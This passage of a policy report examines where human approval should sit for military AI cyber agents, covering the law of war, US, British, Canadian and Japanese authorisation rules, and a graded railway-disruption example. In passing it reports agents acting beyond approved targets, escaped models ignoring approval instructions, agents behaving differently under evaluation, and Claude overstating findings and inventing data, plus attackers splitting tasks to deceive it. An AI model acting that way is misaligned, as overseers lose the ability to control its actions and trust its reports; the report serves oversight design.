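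For many systems, this would amount to a human on the loop. A person would not have to approve each use of force, but a military would find it harder to claim that someone was supervising a system if that person received no information from it and could not stop it. If the provisions covered ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army could not easily reconcile them with its wish for an agent that stays nearly silent.

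The draft would also establish a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The 2026 test incidents suggest this could be useful. Such incidents are rare, so a single unit might see only one and dismiss it as a fault in its own set-up. A shared record would give later approvers a better idea of how an agent is likely to misbehave.

The draft would bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting.

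The draft may not cover cyber operations. It would turn the directive's existing review process into law, so it might keep the cyber exclusion unless its own definitions override it. Another provision, which NOTUS describes, would prohibit the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. That could cover the AI tool that planned the railway operation even if the agent itself was exempt, but this might depend on whether freezing booking software counts as an attack.

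In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. Congress usually completes the annual defence act in December, and both chambers must agree on the wording before the president can sign it, so these provisions may still change. Enforcement may also be weak. The draft would make the Pentagon's director of operational testing responsible for ensuring that systems work as expected, but the administration has asked for a two-thirds cut to that office's budget.

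### When the law of war treats a cyber operation as an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains the main treaty rules on sparing civilians in attacks. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally, and places more specific duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

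These people must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The attacking side must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The article does not require a human in the loop. It covers planners as well as the person who gives the final order, so people can make the necessary judgments before launch. But the duty to cancel is hard to carry out if nobody can reach the agent. The command would face this problem if it learned about the flooded town only after launch.

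Verifying a target is also harder in a network than on a battlefield. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy write that a server or internet address has no clear visible link to its users. Soldiers and civilians often share the same infrastructure, and its function can change. Physical targets can also change function without the attacker noticing. NOTUS reports that early in the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A human approver using an equally old list of servers could make the same kind of mistake.

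The more specific duties apply only if the operation is an "attack". Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers judge violence by its effects, so an operation qualifies if a person could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. A cyber operation that made two trains collide would clearly be an attack. States disagree about whether an operation that only stops a system from working is an attack, and about whether data counts as an object.

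To illustrate the problem, Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allied states, A and B, that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds and exploits multiple targets in near real time with no human intervention. It disables several military systems, but the effects spread to civilian systems and have severe consequences for the population. State A classifies the operation as an attack and must apply the full rules on choosing targets, taking precautions and weighing civilian harm. State B, which classifies it as an ordinary military operation, still has the general duty of constant care but does not consider itself bound by the more specific rules.

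The software and the civilian harm are the same in both cases. The legal duties differ only because the two governments interpret the word "attack" differently. If both states' policies required a senior officer to approve every "attack", the operation would need that approval in State A but not in State B.

States could disagree about whether the railway operation is an attack. Freezing the booking screens for six hours damages nothing physical, so a state with a narrow interpretation would say that it is not an attack. Another state might count the loss of function as damage. Erasing the database would be more serious, but a state that does not regard data as an object could still say that it is not an attack. A commander who wants human approval for either action should therefore name the action in the rule rather than rely on the word "attack".

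Pouw and Pijpers argue that State B's position is the more dangerous, because it may encourage governments to design operations that stay just below the threshold. An AI agent could make this easier by causing many small disruptions, none of which looks violent on its own. But pausing a railway's software usually does less harm than bombing the track, and governments might have less reason to choose the milder method if every temporary disruption counted as an attack. This is a good reason to define attacks carefully in law, but it does not justify leaving disruptive operations without an internal approval rule.

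Pouw and Pijpers trace many of these difficulties to the law's abstract terms and to the shared, largely invisible infrastructure of cyberspace, which caused problems before AI. AI mainly adds speed, scale and unpredictability. People generally remain involved in planning, but their oversight tends to weaken during target selection, execution and monitoring. An adaptive system may also behave differently after lawyers have reviewed it, which makes a single review before use less valuable.

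The law of armed conflict also applies only during an armed conflict, and Pouw and Pijpers think most offensive cyber operations take place outside one. In the railway operation, the adversary's army is still moving towards the border, so an armed conflict may not have begun. If it has not, Article 57 does not apply, and the command must look to human rights law and the other peacetime rules between states, including those on sovereignty. Those rules may restrict the operation more, but they do not supply a ready-made procedure for approving it.

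### British policy and international commitments

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI, is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. A cyber agent should therefore fall within it. But British policy makes the degree of human involvement depend on the context, so a unit would still have to decide whether an agent needs approval before it acts.

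The United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. It covers military AI generally, which would include cyber agents. It calls for a responsible human chain of command and for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses. But it is not legally binding, and a government could endorse it without changing who approves a cyber operation.

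The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons are less relevant to cyber operations, because a treaty on lethal weapons would probably not cover an agent that freezes booking software. States have held the talks since 2014 under a convention on conventional weapons, and about 30 countries want a ban. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. Progress has been lacking, and Just Security attributes this partly to disagreement about how to define the weapons.

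In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A commitment that broad would include military cyber agents. So far, however, it is a political proposal with no approval procedure, and governments already disagree about whether control requires more than a decision to launch.

| Rule | Binding force | Coverage of cyber | Human act required |
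|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binds the Pentagon and US forces; update ordered in June 2026 | Excluded by section 1.1.b(1) | Judgment over the use of force, which can come before launch |
| Pentagon AI ethical principles (2020) | Department policy; future uncertain | Yes, as part of AI in general | Exercise judgment and care; be able to deactivate the system |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Presidential order to US agencies | Yes, through its general AI policy | Monitor the system and correct it as needed |
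| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | None unless enacted | Doubtful; the provision on planning attacks may apply | Supervise, be able to intervene, and keep records |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Treaty law for its parties; many rules also bind others as custom | Yes in armed conflict, but the specific duties require an "attack" | Verify the target, limit civilian harm, and cancel if necessary |
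| JSP 936 | Internal British defence policy | Yes, as part of AI in defence | Involvement that suits the context |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Political commitment only | Yes, as part of military AI in general | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty agreed | Probably not, unless the effect is lethal | Not agreed |
| British call of November 2026 | Political proposal | Yes, if applied to all AI | Keep control, with no defined approval step |

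## Choosing which decisions need a human

No public rule covering cyber agents lists the steps at which an agent must wait for a person, so whoever runs the operation has to choose them, without a settled method for doing so. Dotterrer and colleagues write that the best points for human direction in an offensive operation "remain undefined", and that the right degree of independence varies by phase.

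Civilian guidance is a reasonable place to start. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also say that people, rather than the agent, should decide when it needs approval. The agencies wrote for organisations that run agents on their own systems, so an armed force has to add questions about adversaries and other countries.

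### Listing and grading the decisions

Staff first list every kind of action the agent could take between planning and withdrawal, including actions nobody intends. They should do this while designers are still building the agent, because gates, decision points where the agent cannot continue until a person approves, are hard to add later. In *Human-Centred AI in Military Cyber Operations*, Maathuis similarly wants designers to set an AI-based cyber weapon's levels of autonomy during the design phase.

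Six decisions come up in most offensive operations: selecting the target, entering a new network, leaving the approved target set, causing an effect, leaving access in place, and stopping. Staff can grade each of them with five questions:

- How hard would the step be to undo?
- How far could it spread beyond the intended machines?
- How much do civilians depend on the systems it touches?
- How likely is the adversary to see it as an escalation?
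- Does it cross a border, by using the territory, infrastructure or intelligence sources of a country outside the conflict?

The first four get a low, medium or high grade. The last gets a yes or no, and a yes counts as high.

The worst grade should determine how much human oversight a step gets. If staff averaged the grades, four low grades could offset a high one for deleting a hospital's records. A step with any high grade needs a human in the loop to approve it. If the worst grade is medium, a human on the loop is enough, provided that person can see what the agent is doing and stop it in time. Otherwise, the step needs approval. A step with only low grades needs no human oversight, but the agent should still log it.

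Staff should grade each step only on what it adds to the actions somebody has already approved, because otherwise every move inside an enemy network would be graded high. The exception is selecting a target, which touches no machine and so should get the same grades as the effect it leads to.

The rule is crude, and two officers may well grade the same step differently. Their disagreement is useful if it leads someone to check, for example, who else uses the server.

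### What each gate gains and costs

Human approval is least burdensome at target selection, because the agent has not launched yet. Review does not slow the agent down, and staff have days to trace who depends on the target system. A mistake at this stage carries over into every later approval. The main burden is on the approver's attention, since AI target development can produce more proposals than one official can study. The approver should also see the options that planners or their software rejected.

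Requiring human approval before an agent enters a new network gives someone a chance to ask who owns the network and how the adversary would react to finding an intruder there. It also slows the operation and makes it harder to keep secret, because defenders may find the agent while it waits for an answer or detect the message it sends to request approval.

Planners should define a "network" by its owner and purpose. If they used technical divisions instead, the agent might have to stop for approval dozens of times inside one headquarters. Cloud computing makes a network harder to define because an army's data may be stored on a company's machines in another country. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the ECHOTRIBBLE documents, the Army's software could reach targets in the cloud.

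The test incidents of 2026 are the best argument for requiring human approval before an agent acts outside the approved target set. This requirement means missing some opportunities. If the adversary moves its booking accounts to a new server overnight, the agent has to wait while somebody checks the server. If an agent constantly requests approval, its target list is probably poor, and planners should redo it.

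Instructing an agent to ask for approval is a weak safeguard, as OpenAI's escaped models showed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "just-in-time credentials" for high-impact actions, so that the agent receives a login only when it needs one. A military command could release the login only after a person approves the action. This works well on the command's own systems but less well on an adversary's, where an agent built for intrusion may find another login by itself.

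A human should approve the effect, because the agencies' examples of serious errors include system resets and the deletion of critical records. Approval should specify the action, its extent and its duration, because "neutralise", the word used in the documents Biddle obtained, would let the agent choose between a temporary outage and a deletion. The command needs either a link to the agent when it is about to cause the effect, or to approve the effect before launch.

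The decision to leave access in place is easy to overlook because the mission seems to be over. An adversary that finds a hidden login months later may take it as preparation for an attack. But if an official refuses to keep the access, the force may need months to get back in. An approval to keep the access should have an expiry date and name someone responsible for it.

Anyone supervising the agent should be able to halt it without approval, and the agencies recommend that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. Some stops will be false alarms. Stopping halfway through a database change can also do damage, so designers have to define a safe state for the agent to stop in. Restarting should need the same approval as the interrupted step.

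### Where people decided in the 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state. Dotterrer and colleagues count this operation as the first documented autonomous cyber attack. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

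People chose the targets, approved the change from surveying a target to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen logins to go further into a network (at least for the most sensitive systems), and decided how much data to take and keep. Between these four decisions the agents mostly worked alone, carrying out several operations a second at peak times. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

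The group seems to have automated routine work and used people where the operation was about to become riskier or more valuable. The first three points are close to those that the five questions would lead to, though the group was presumably not trying to protect civilians. The campaign is good evidence that an operation can pursue many targets at once even when people must approve a few of its steps.

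The espionage campaign doesn't show that approval gates restrain anyone, because the people at those gates wanted the intrusions to succeed. It also had no effect phase, in which attackers disrupt or damage systems. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so people may have made other decisions that Anthropic couldn't see.

The human operators also had to work from unreliable reports. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Ten minutes gave the operators little time to check several hours of this work.

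In Anthropic's example of a database theft, one of the human approval gates came too late. Claude logged in with stolen credentials, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results and sorted them by value, which took two to six hours. A person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. That person could still decide which data to keep, but refusing would not have undone the copying or removed the hidden account.

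A milder version of the problem arose during the break-in phase. Claude tested its method on the target and received responses before anyone approved the attack, so the defenders could have noticed an attack that no person had yet authorised.

The approver in the railway operation could be in the same position. To prepare for the freeze, the agent might lock out the software's administrators so that they could not reverse it. If the agent requested approval only after that, a refusal would not restore the administrators' access. Planners can avoid this by working backwards from the harm to the last moment at which a refusal would leave everything as it was, and putting the gate there.

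### Releasing tasks one at a time

Army Cyber Command is working in the opposite direction, starting with people watching its agents and then deciding, task by task, what the agents may do alone. In April 2026 it created Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people that builds agents for existing jobs, such as data engineer and host analyst. DefenseScoop reported that by August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" and agents were searching the Pentagon's network every day.

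Lt. Gen. Eubank outlined the process in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). Each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, and trains to the same standard as a person in that role. It then goes on a mission while a human watches. If it makes a mistake, staff retrain it in the correct method. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that agents practise in an isolated test environment before they work on the Army's part of the network. Ceder reported that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may continue a task unsupervised.

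Eubank said in August that the command had not let any agents "assume risk on their own behalf". He was describing the position at the time, which is weaker than a permanent ban. The statement also doesn't specify when a human accepts the risk. If an agent disconnects an infected laptop, an analyst in the loop may have accepted the risk by approving that disconnection, or the board may have accepted it from outside the loop by releasing the task months earlier.

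Task-by-task release is sensible for agents that defend the Army's own network, where staff can undo many mistakes. Eubank said in October that none of the agents had strayed. The main weakness is the comparison with human training. A qualified analyst who has only ever disconnected laptops would probably hesitate before disconnecting a hospital server, and the 2026 incidents give little reason to expect the same of an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations, so good behaviour under observation may not continue afterwards.

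A permission could also come to cover actions with higher stakes than the board considered. For example, the board might release "disconnect an infected machine" based on evidence from laptops, and the agent might later apply it to servers. The board can prevent this by naming the kinds of machine that a release covers. An agent retrained after a mistake is also not quite the same agent that the board assessed. The board should review its releases after any significant change, since Directive 3000.09 does not require new tests for cyber agents.

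Decisions that are safe to release individually can also be unsafe to release together. The task force has mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made of agents. The board might reasonably release detection, analysis and disconnection one by one, then find that no person is involved between the first alert and the disconnection. The intruders in the 2025 campaign exploited a similar weakness when they divided their attack into tasks that each looked legitimate to Claude.

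The meaning of supervision may already be changing. In August Eubank said humans were "in and on the loop". In October he said all work had a human in the loop, but according to Ceder, the agents check in with the human team daily. A daily check-in can count as supervision, but not as approval of each action. Eubank also said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, the agent does about three months of human work between check-ins.

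Eubank wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", but in the published accounts of his speeches he gives no rule for restoring them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to withdraw autonomy and access after failures. A simple safeguard would be for each reduction to expire unless the board renews it.

In Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), Eubank said that AI developments the command had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived, which puts pressure on the command to move quickly. The US Army reported in 2025 that the command's AI Governance Board had begun its oversight with an automated document reviewer, whose mistakes would do much less harm than disconnecting a hospital. The board may therefore have had little practice with dangerous tasks.

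Civilian users also loosen their control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that people approved everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions with the company's coding agent, and that this share rose with experience. Some of this trust may be justified, since experienced users know better which tasks the agent does well.

### The graded autonomy model

The National Defense University researchers whose formula for commander's intent appeared earlier have also proposed a scale of autonomy. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, distinguish five levels:

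1. Assistive: the system gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides.
2. Advisory: the system ranks the options and shapes possible courses of action, and a person still decides.
3. Supervisory: the system carries out limited tasks within set parameters, and a person oversees it and can intervene.
4. Conditional: the system selects and carries out actions within a defined mission, under authority that people gave beforehand.
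5. High autonomy: the system adapts and directs itself across complex environments, with no person at the moment of action.

Each level has its own risks and a matching form of human involvement. At level 3, for instance, the concern is that people will watch passively and come to treat the machine's actions as normal, so the proposed safeguards are fixed intervention points and compulsory reviews. At level 5, the proposed safeguards are testing before deployment and limits set in doctrine.

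The model is most useful at the lower levels, where an approval rule can give false reassurance. At level 2 a person makes every decision, but requiring human approval at target selection would still leave much of the selection to software. Annett and Giordano want the person to question the system's assumptions, which takes longer than reading its first recommendation.

The levels are less helpful for placing gates, because one agent can occupy several of them in a single operation. In the railway operation, the agent would be at level 4 while choosing its route between approved machines, and close to level 1 when it requested permission for the freeze. Annett and Giordano had themselves made this point the year before in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), where they argued that a system with some autonomous functions is not autonomous as a whole. They would give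 systems more latitude to sort intelligence but require immediate human approval for designating targets. The Army's task-by-task releases follow this idea more closely than the five levels do.

Annett and Giordano would require human checks at "defined escalation thresholds", but they leave others to define those thresholds. They also give no rule for decisions that are both risky and urgent.

### Grading the railway operation

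The grades below assume that the agent can contact the command, that the command can enforce the list of approved army machines, and that the planners know the civilian railway uses the same software.

| Step | Hard to undo | Spread | Civilian dependence | Escalation | Border crossed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the booking software as the target | Medium | Medium | High | High | No | Human in |
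| Entering through the rented server with the ally's login | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Yes | Human in |
| Moving between approved army machines | Low | Low | Low | Low | No | No gate |
| Copying itself onto an approved army machine | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | No | Human on |
| Moving to a machine outside the approved list | Medium | High | High | Medium | Possibly | Human in |
| Freezing the army's booking screens for six hours | Medium | Medium | High | High | No | Human in |
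| Erasing the database | High | Medium | High | High | No | Human in, under a separate order |
| Removing the agent's own files | Medium | Low | Low | Low | No | Human on |
| Keeping a login for later use | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Yes | Human in |
| Stopping | Low | Low | Low | Low | No | No gate |

If the operation goes to plan, people approve four things: the target, the entry, the freeze and any login left behind. The agent would request approval to move to an unlisted machine only if something changed. Erasing the database would be a different operation, so approval of the freeze should never cover it.

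The verdict on the freeze is fairly robust. If the planners found that the railway had switched to other software, civilian dependence would fall to low, but the risk of escalation during ceasefire talks would still require a human in the loop.

The two "human on" verdicts are more fragile because they depend on the connection. If the agent had to stay silent to avoid detection, nobody could supervise the copying. The command would then have to approve a fixed number of copies before launch or have the designers remove the copying function.

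### When there are too many gates

A cautious commander who requires human approval for every row of this table may get less careful review of the requests that matter most. Suppose the army's network has 300 machines and the agent requests permission before moving to each one. The officer on shift receives 300 nearly identical requests, almost all of them harmless. By request 211, which is for a machine that runs the railway's signals, the officer is probably approving by habit.

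Dotterrer and colleagues weigh the speed lost to constant checks against the errors that build up unnoticed when checks are too rare. Constant requests for approval may cause both problems, because the agent waits each time and the person stops reading the requests. mvidmar, a newsletter writer, quotes Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Many of those approvals were no doubt correct, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness.

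One option is to let software approve routine requests. Anthropic's coding agent has a mode in which a second model, rather than the user, checks each action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and requiring a person's approval as well for high-stakes ones. This could save a lot of time, but agents built on the same model may miss the same problems.

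Far fewer gates are also possible. Anthropic found that 73 per cent of the actions agents took through its public interface had a human in the loop, while only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. If the organisations using those agents had required approval only for irreversible actions, people would have had to review fewer than one action in a hundred. The share would probably be higher in a cyber attack, since about half of the activity in the study was software engineering, and irreversibility is only one of the five questions.

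The commander in the railway operation could replace the 300 requests with a single decision about the list of approved machines. An officer would have time to go through that list with someone who knows the railway, and might notice the signals computer before the agent launched. The command would also need fewer reviewers on each shift.

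## How high the authority should sit: president, minister, independent body or commander

A force that leaves only a few decisions to humans still has to settle who makes them. The officer on shift can tell whether a server belongs on the approved list but may not know that ceasefire talks are under way, while a president who knows about the talks probably doesn't know about the server.

Governments have placed this authority with the president, with the defence secretary and the cyber command, with two ministers acting together, and with an independent commission.

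### Presidential approval under PPD-20

From October 2012 until August 2018, Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) reserved approval of the riskiest American cyber operations for the president. The directive was top secret, but The Guardian published it in June 2013 after Edward Snowden leaked it, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, the text of the directive, required "specific Presidential approval" for any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", meaning loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to US foreign policy, or serious economic impact on the United States. Even espionage needed the president's approval if it was likely to have any of these consequences.

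The head of the department proposing the operation decided whether such consequences were likely. This was awkward, because an official who wants an operation to go ahead has a reason to predict a mild reaction.

A different clause probably sent more operations to the president. It required the government to obtain consent from any country where it expected a cyber effect, and from any country hosting the US systems it used. Without that consent, an offensive operation could go ahead only as a military action the president had approved or under a presidential exception. Almost any offensive operation against an unwilling state therefore needed a presidential decision in some form, however small the expected damage.

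Presidential approval could cover more than one operation. A president who approved a military action could approve the cyber operations specified in it at the same time, so commanders did not have to seek approval for each one. The president could also approve criteria for responding to persistent hacking, and departments could act within them as long as significant consequences were unlikely.

Departments took unresolved policy questions to a working group run by the president's national security staff. Disagreements went up to a committee of deputy department heads, then to the heads themselves. They had to consider the possible loss of intelligence, the risk of retaliation, who owned and used the affected networks, and whether the operation would encourage other countries to do the same.

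In an emergency, the defence secretary could act against an imminent threat or ongoing attack without the president's approval if there was no time to ask for it. The action had to be non-lethal, limited to what was necessary, and unlikely to have significant consequences. This last condition made the exception narrow, because significant consequences were the main reason an operation needed the president's approval. The exception would have been most useful for defensive actions with effects inside the United States, which also needed presidential approval.

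PPD-20 set no expiry date for approvals. Departments had to report to the president on emergency actions as soon as feasible, and on the use and effectiveness of all their effects operations once a year. The directive did not require anyone to tell Congress.

### Delegation under NSPM-13

President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that the memorandum let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive cyber operations, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. The Pentagon and Cyber Command could then authorise operations without White House approval, according to CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*.

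Ney's description suggests that the president approves a class of operations within limits, and that the secretary or Cyber Command approves the individual operations. The limits and any expiry date are secret. The best-known early use came in 2018, when Cyber Command disrupted internet access at a Russian "troll farm" that had spread disinformation around the 2016 US election.

The State Department and other agencies objected that the memorandum gave too little weight to diplomacy, human rights and privately owned infrastructure. It had also largely prevented the State Department from telling foreign countries when an operation used private infrastructure on their territory. In May 2022 the Biden administration reached an agreement to give the department more ability to monitor operations (CyberScoop, *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*). By November the Pentagon had kept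 most of its powers, and a revised memorandum was awaiting Biden's review. The revision would require the Pentagon to send the White House details of its plans well in advance, and would let other agencies challenge an operation through a documented dispute process. No public text shows what Biden signed.

The memorandum's status in 2026 is also uncertain. In March the Trump administration was reportedly planning to update it (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026, *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*). In August a law firm's briefing, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, still used NSPM-13 as its point of comparison for approving military operations. That suggests nobody had announced a replacement, but it is weak evidence because the memorandum is classified.

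### What Congress learns

Section 394 of Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces, is titled *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. It directs the defence secretary to conduct cyber operations "when appropriately authorized to do so", but does not specify who must authorise them. It also treats secret military cyber operations as a "traditional military activity". This exempts them from the rules for covert action, which require a written finding from the president, and so makes delegation much easier.

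A provision that Congress passed in December 2022 lets the president approve a whole campaign. The president may authorise the secretary to respond in foreign cyberspace through Cyber Command after determining that a foreign power is conducting an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyber attacks against the government or critical infrastructure. The provision sets no time limit on the authorisation.

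The defence committees in Congress hear about operations afterwards. Under sections 394 to 396, the last two of which are in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the secretary must give them:

- written notice within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation";
- written notice within 48 hours of using a cyber capability as a weapon, if a military department has approved it for that use under international law;
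- a quarterly briefing on the previous quarter's military cyber operations;
- the combined results of legal reviews of cyber weapons, also quarterly.

An operation counts as sensitive if it is meant to cause a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities, and if it carries a medium or high risk of problems such as collateral effects, lost intelligence, political retaliation or unintended detection. The secretary can designate other operations as sensitive. Covert actions are exempt, as are exercises to which all affected countries have consented.

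The military estimates political retaliation in its own planning documents, so whether the 48-hour notice is required depends partly on a forecast by the organisation that wants to act. The duty to report a sensitive operation also does not apply in an openly acknowledged war, although the notice about weapons may still be required.

In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Katherine Sutton* said the Pentagon was often several years late in sending Congress required reports on cyber matters. Sutton replied that the department expected to finish most of the highest-priority ones by early summer. This criticism was about reporting in general, so the 48-hour notices may have been on time.

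### Two ministers in Canada

Under Canada's Communications Security Establishment Act, in force since 2019, the defence minister authorises both types of cyber operation that the country's civilian signals intelligence agency may conduct. For an active operation, which can disrupt or interfere with a foreign state's activities, the foreign minister must request or consent to the authorisation. For a defensive operation, which protects government and other designated systems, the defence minister only has to consult the foreign minister.

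The foreign minister can therefore block an active operation but can only argue against a defensive one. This division makes sense if defensive operations are more urgent and less likely to provoke another country. But the Act classifies operations by purpose, and a defensive operation can disable a server abroad.

An authorisation can cover "activities or classes of activities" and last for up to a year. The Act lets the agency modify, disrupt or delete data under an authorisation, so a single one could allow both a six-hour freeze and a permanent erasure unless the minister excluded one of them. The agency may not cause death or bodily harm intentionally or through criminal negligence, and it may not wilfully try to obstruct justice or democracy.

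The head of the agency must tell the defence minister about any significant change in the facts behind the authorisation, and must report on the outcome within 90 days after the authorisation expires. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine the operations afterwards. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve authorisations for foreign intelligence and cybersecurity, but cyber operations need only ministerial approval, even when they would destroy a foreign system.

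The review agency found that applications for the early authorisations did not contain enough detail for ministers to understand the scope of the classes of activity they were approving. Approval by one minister who knows what the operators intend to do is a stronger check than approval by two who have seen only a vague description.

The Act does not give the foreign minister a veto over the Canadian armed forces. When the agency assists the forces, it acts under their authority and legal limits, so a military operation could avoid the two-minister rule.

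### An independent commission in Japan

In May 2025 Japan passed two laws on active cyber defence. They allow specially designated police officers to access and disable a server involved in a cyber attack if serious harm to people or property is otherwise likely. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to take part when a sophisticated, organised attack from abroad threatens important systems and the police need the military's special capabilities.

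In Japan, the police and the military normally need prior approval from the Cyber Communications Information Oversight Commission, an independent body with a chair and four other members. The prime minister appoints them with the consent of the Diet (parliament). If the server is in another country, the authorities must also consult the foreign minister. Each approval covers a particular measure against a server, and there is no general fixed term like Canada's one year.

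If there is no time to obtain approval, officers may act without it and notify the commission promptly afterwards. The commission can then examine what they did and recommend changes. This exception could become routine, because the power applies only to urgent dangers. The commission reports to the Diet every year. If those reports list prior approvals and after-the-fact notices separately, legislators will be able to see how often officers acted without prior approval.

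The government promulgated the laws on 23 May 2025 and had 18 months to bring the powers to disable servers into force, so those powers should have been available by late November 2026. It has until November 2027 to bring in the wider powers to analyse communications data. There is no public record yet of how the commission handles real requests or how long it takes.

Japan's system is the only one of the four in which someone outside the political and military chain can refuse an operation before it begins. Its officials also have a much narrower job than a US president considering an offensive operation. They decide whether a measure is necessary and proportionate to stop an attack, and a small expert body can reasonably do that. Deciding whether to slow an army's advance would be a political choice, and it is hard to see why five unelected people should make it.

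| System | Who approves | What the approval covers | Duration | Who hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-20 (2012–2018) | The president, for significant consequences, effects inside the US and exceptions to foreign consent | One operation, a military action, or responses within approved criteria | No general limit | The president, at least yearly |
| NSPM-13 (2018) | The defence secretary or Cyber Command, within limits the president has delegated | Probably individual operations within a delegated class | Secret | Congress, within 48 hours for sensitive operations and otherwise quarterly |
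| Canada's Act (2019) | The defence minister, with the foreign minister's request or consent for active operations | Activities or classes of activities | Up to one year | The defence minister; the review agency can investigate |
| Japan's laws (2025) | An independent commission, except in urgent cases; the prime minister must also order any military role | A measure against an attacking server | No general fixed term | The commission in urgent cases; the Diet yearly |

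### The argument over delegation

Central approval has a democratic advantage because a president or prime minister can lose office over a reckless attack, while voters cannot remove a general. Secrecy weakens this advantage, because voters rarely find out who approved an operation or even that it happened. The more important advantage is probably that legislators with access to classified information can question a minister about a decision the minister personally made.

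A central authority also sees activities that one command may miss. The National Interest's *More Oversight Won't Slow Down America's Fight Against Ransomware* reports that officials who wanted to revise NSPM-13 hoped to keep military operations from interfering with diplomacy or espionage, and to avoid friction with the countries whose networks the operations used.

Supporters of delegation say that an operation can lose its chance while waiting for this wider view. A login may stop working, or an administrator may fix the flaw that the intruders planned to use. WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture* reports that Representative Mike Gallagher and Senator Angus King defended NSPM-13 in a 2022 letter to Biden as an "agile" way for the Pentagon to plan and conduct time-sensitive operations. John Bolton, who promoted the memorandum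 as Trump's national security adviser, later wrote that the earlier process had been "frozen solid". James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told CyberScoop that the State Department had been slow to agree to operations, which had caused trouble in joint ones.

Commanders may also understand the operation better. They know how reliable the tool is and whether it has failed before. A president usually relies on a short summary written by people who want an answer, and can easily approve the operation without learning much about it.

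Little public evidence shows how much delegation changed the pace. In WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*, a White House official said about a year after the change that the new process was much quicker than the old one. A source told CyberScoop that Cyber Command had achieved "a bunch of good wins" against Russian operations around the war in Ukraine, and that these helped the Pentagon keep its authority. Both accounts come from people inside the government, and neither includes the number of operations before and after 2018 or the average wait for approval.

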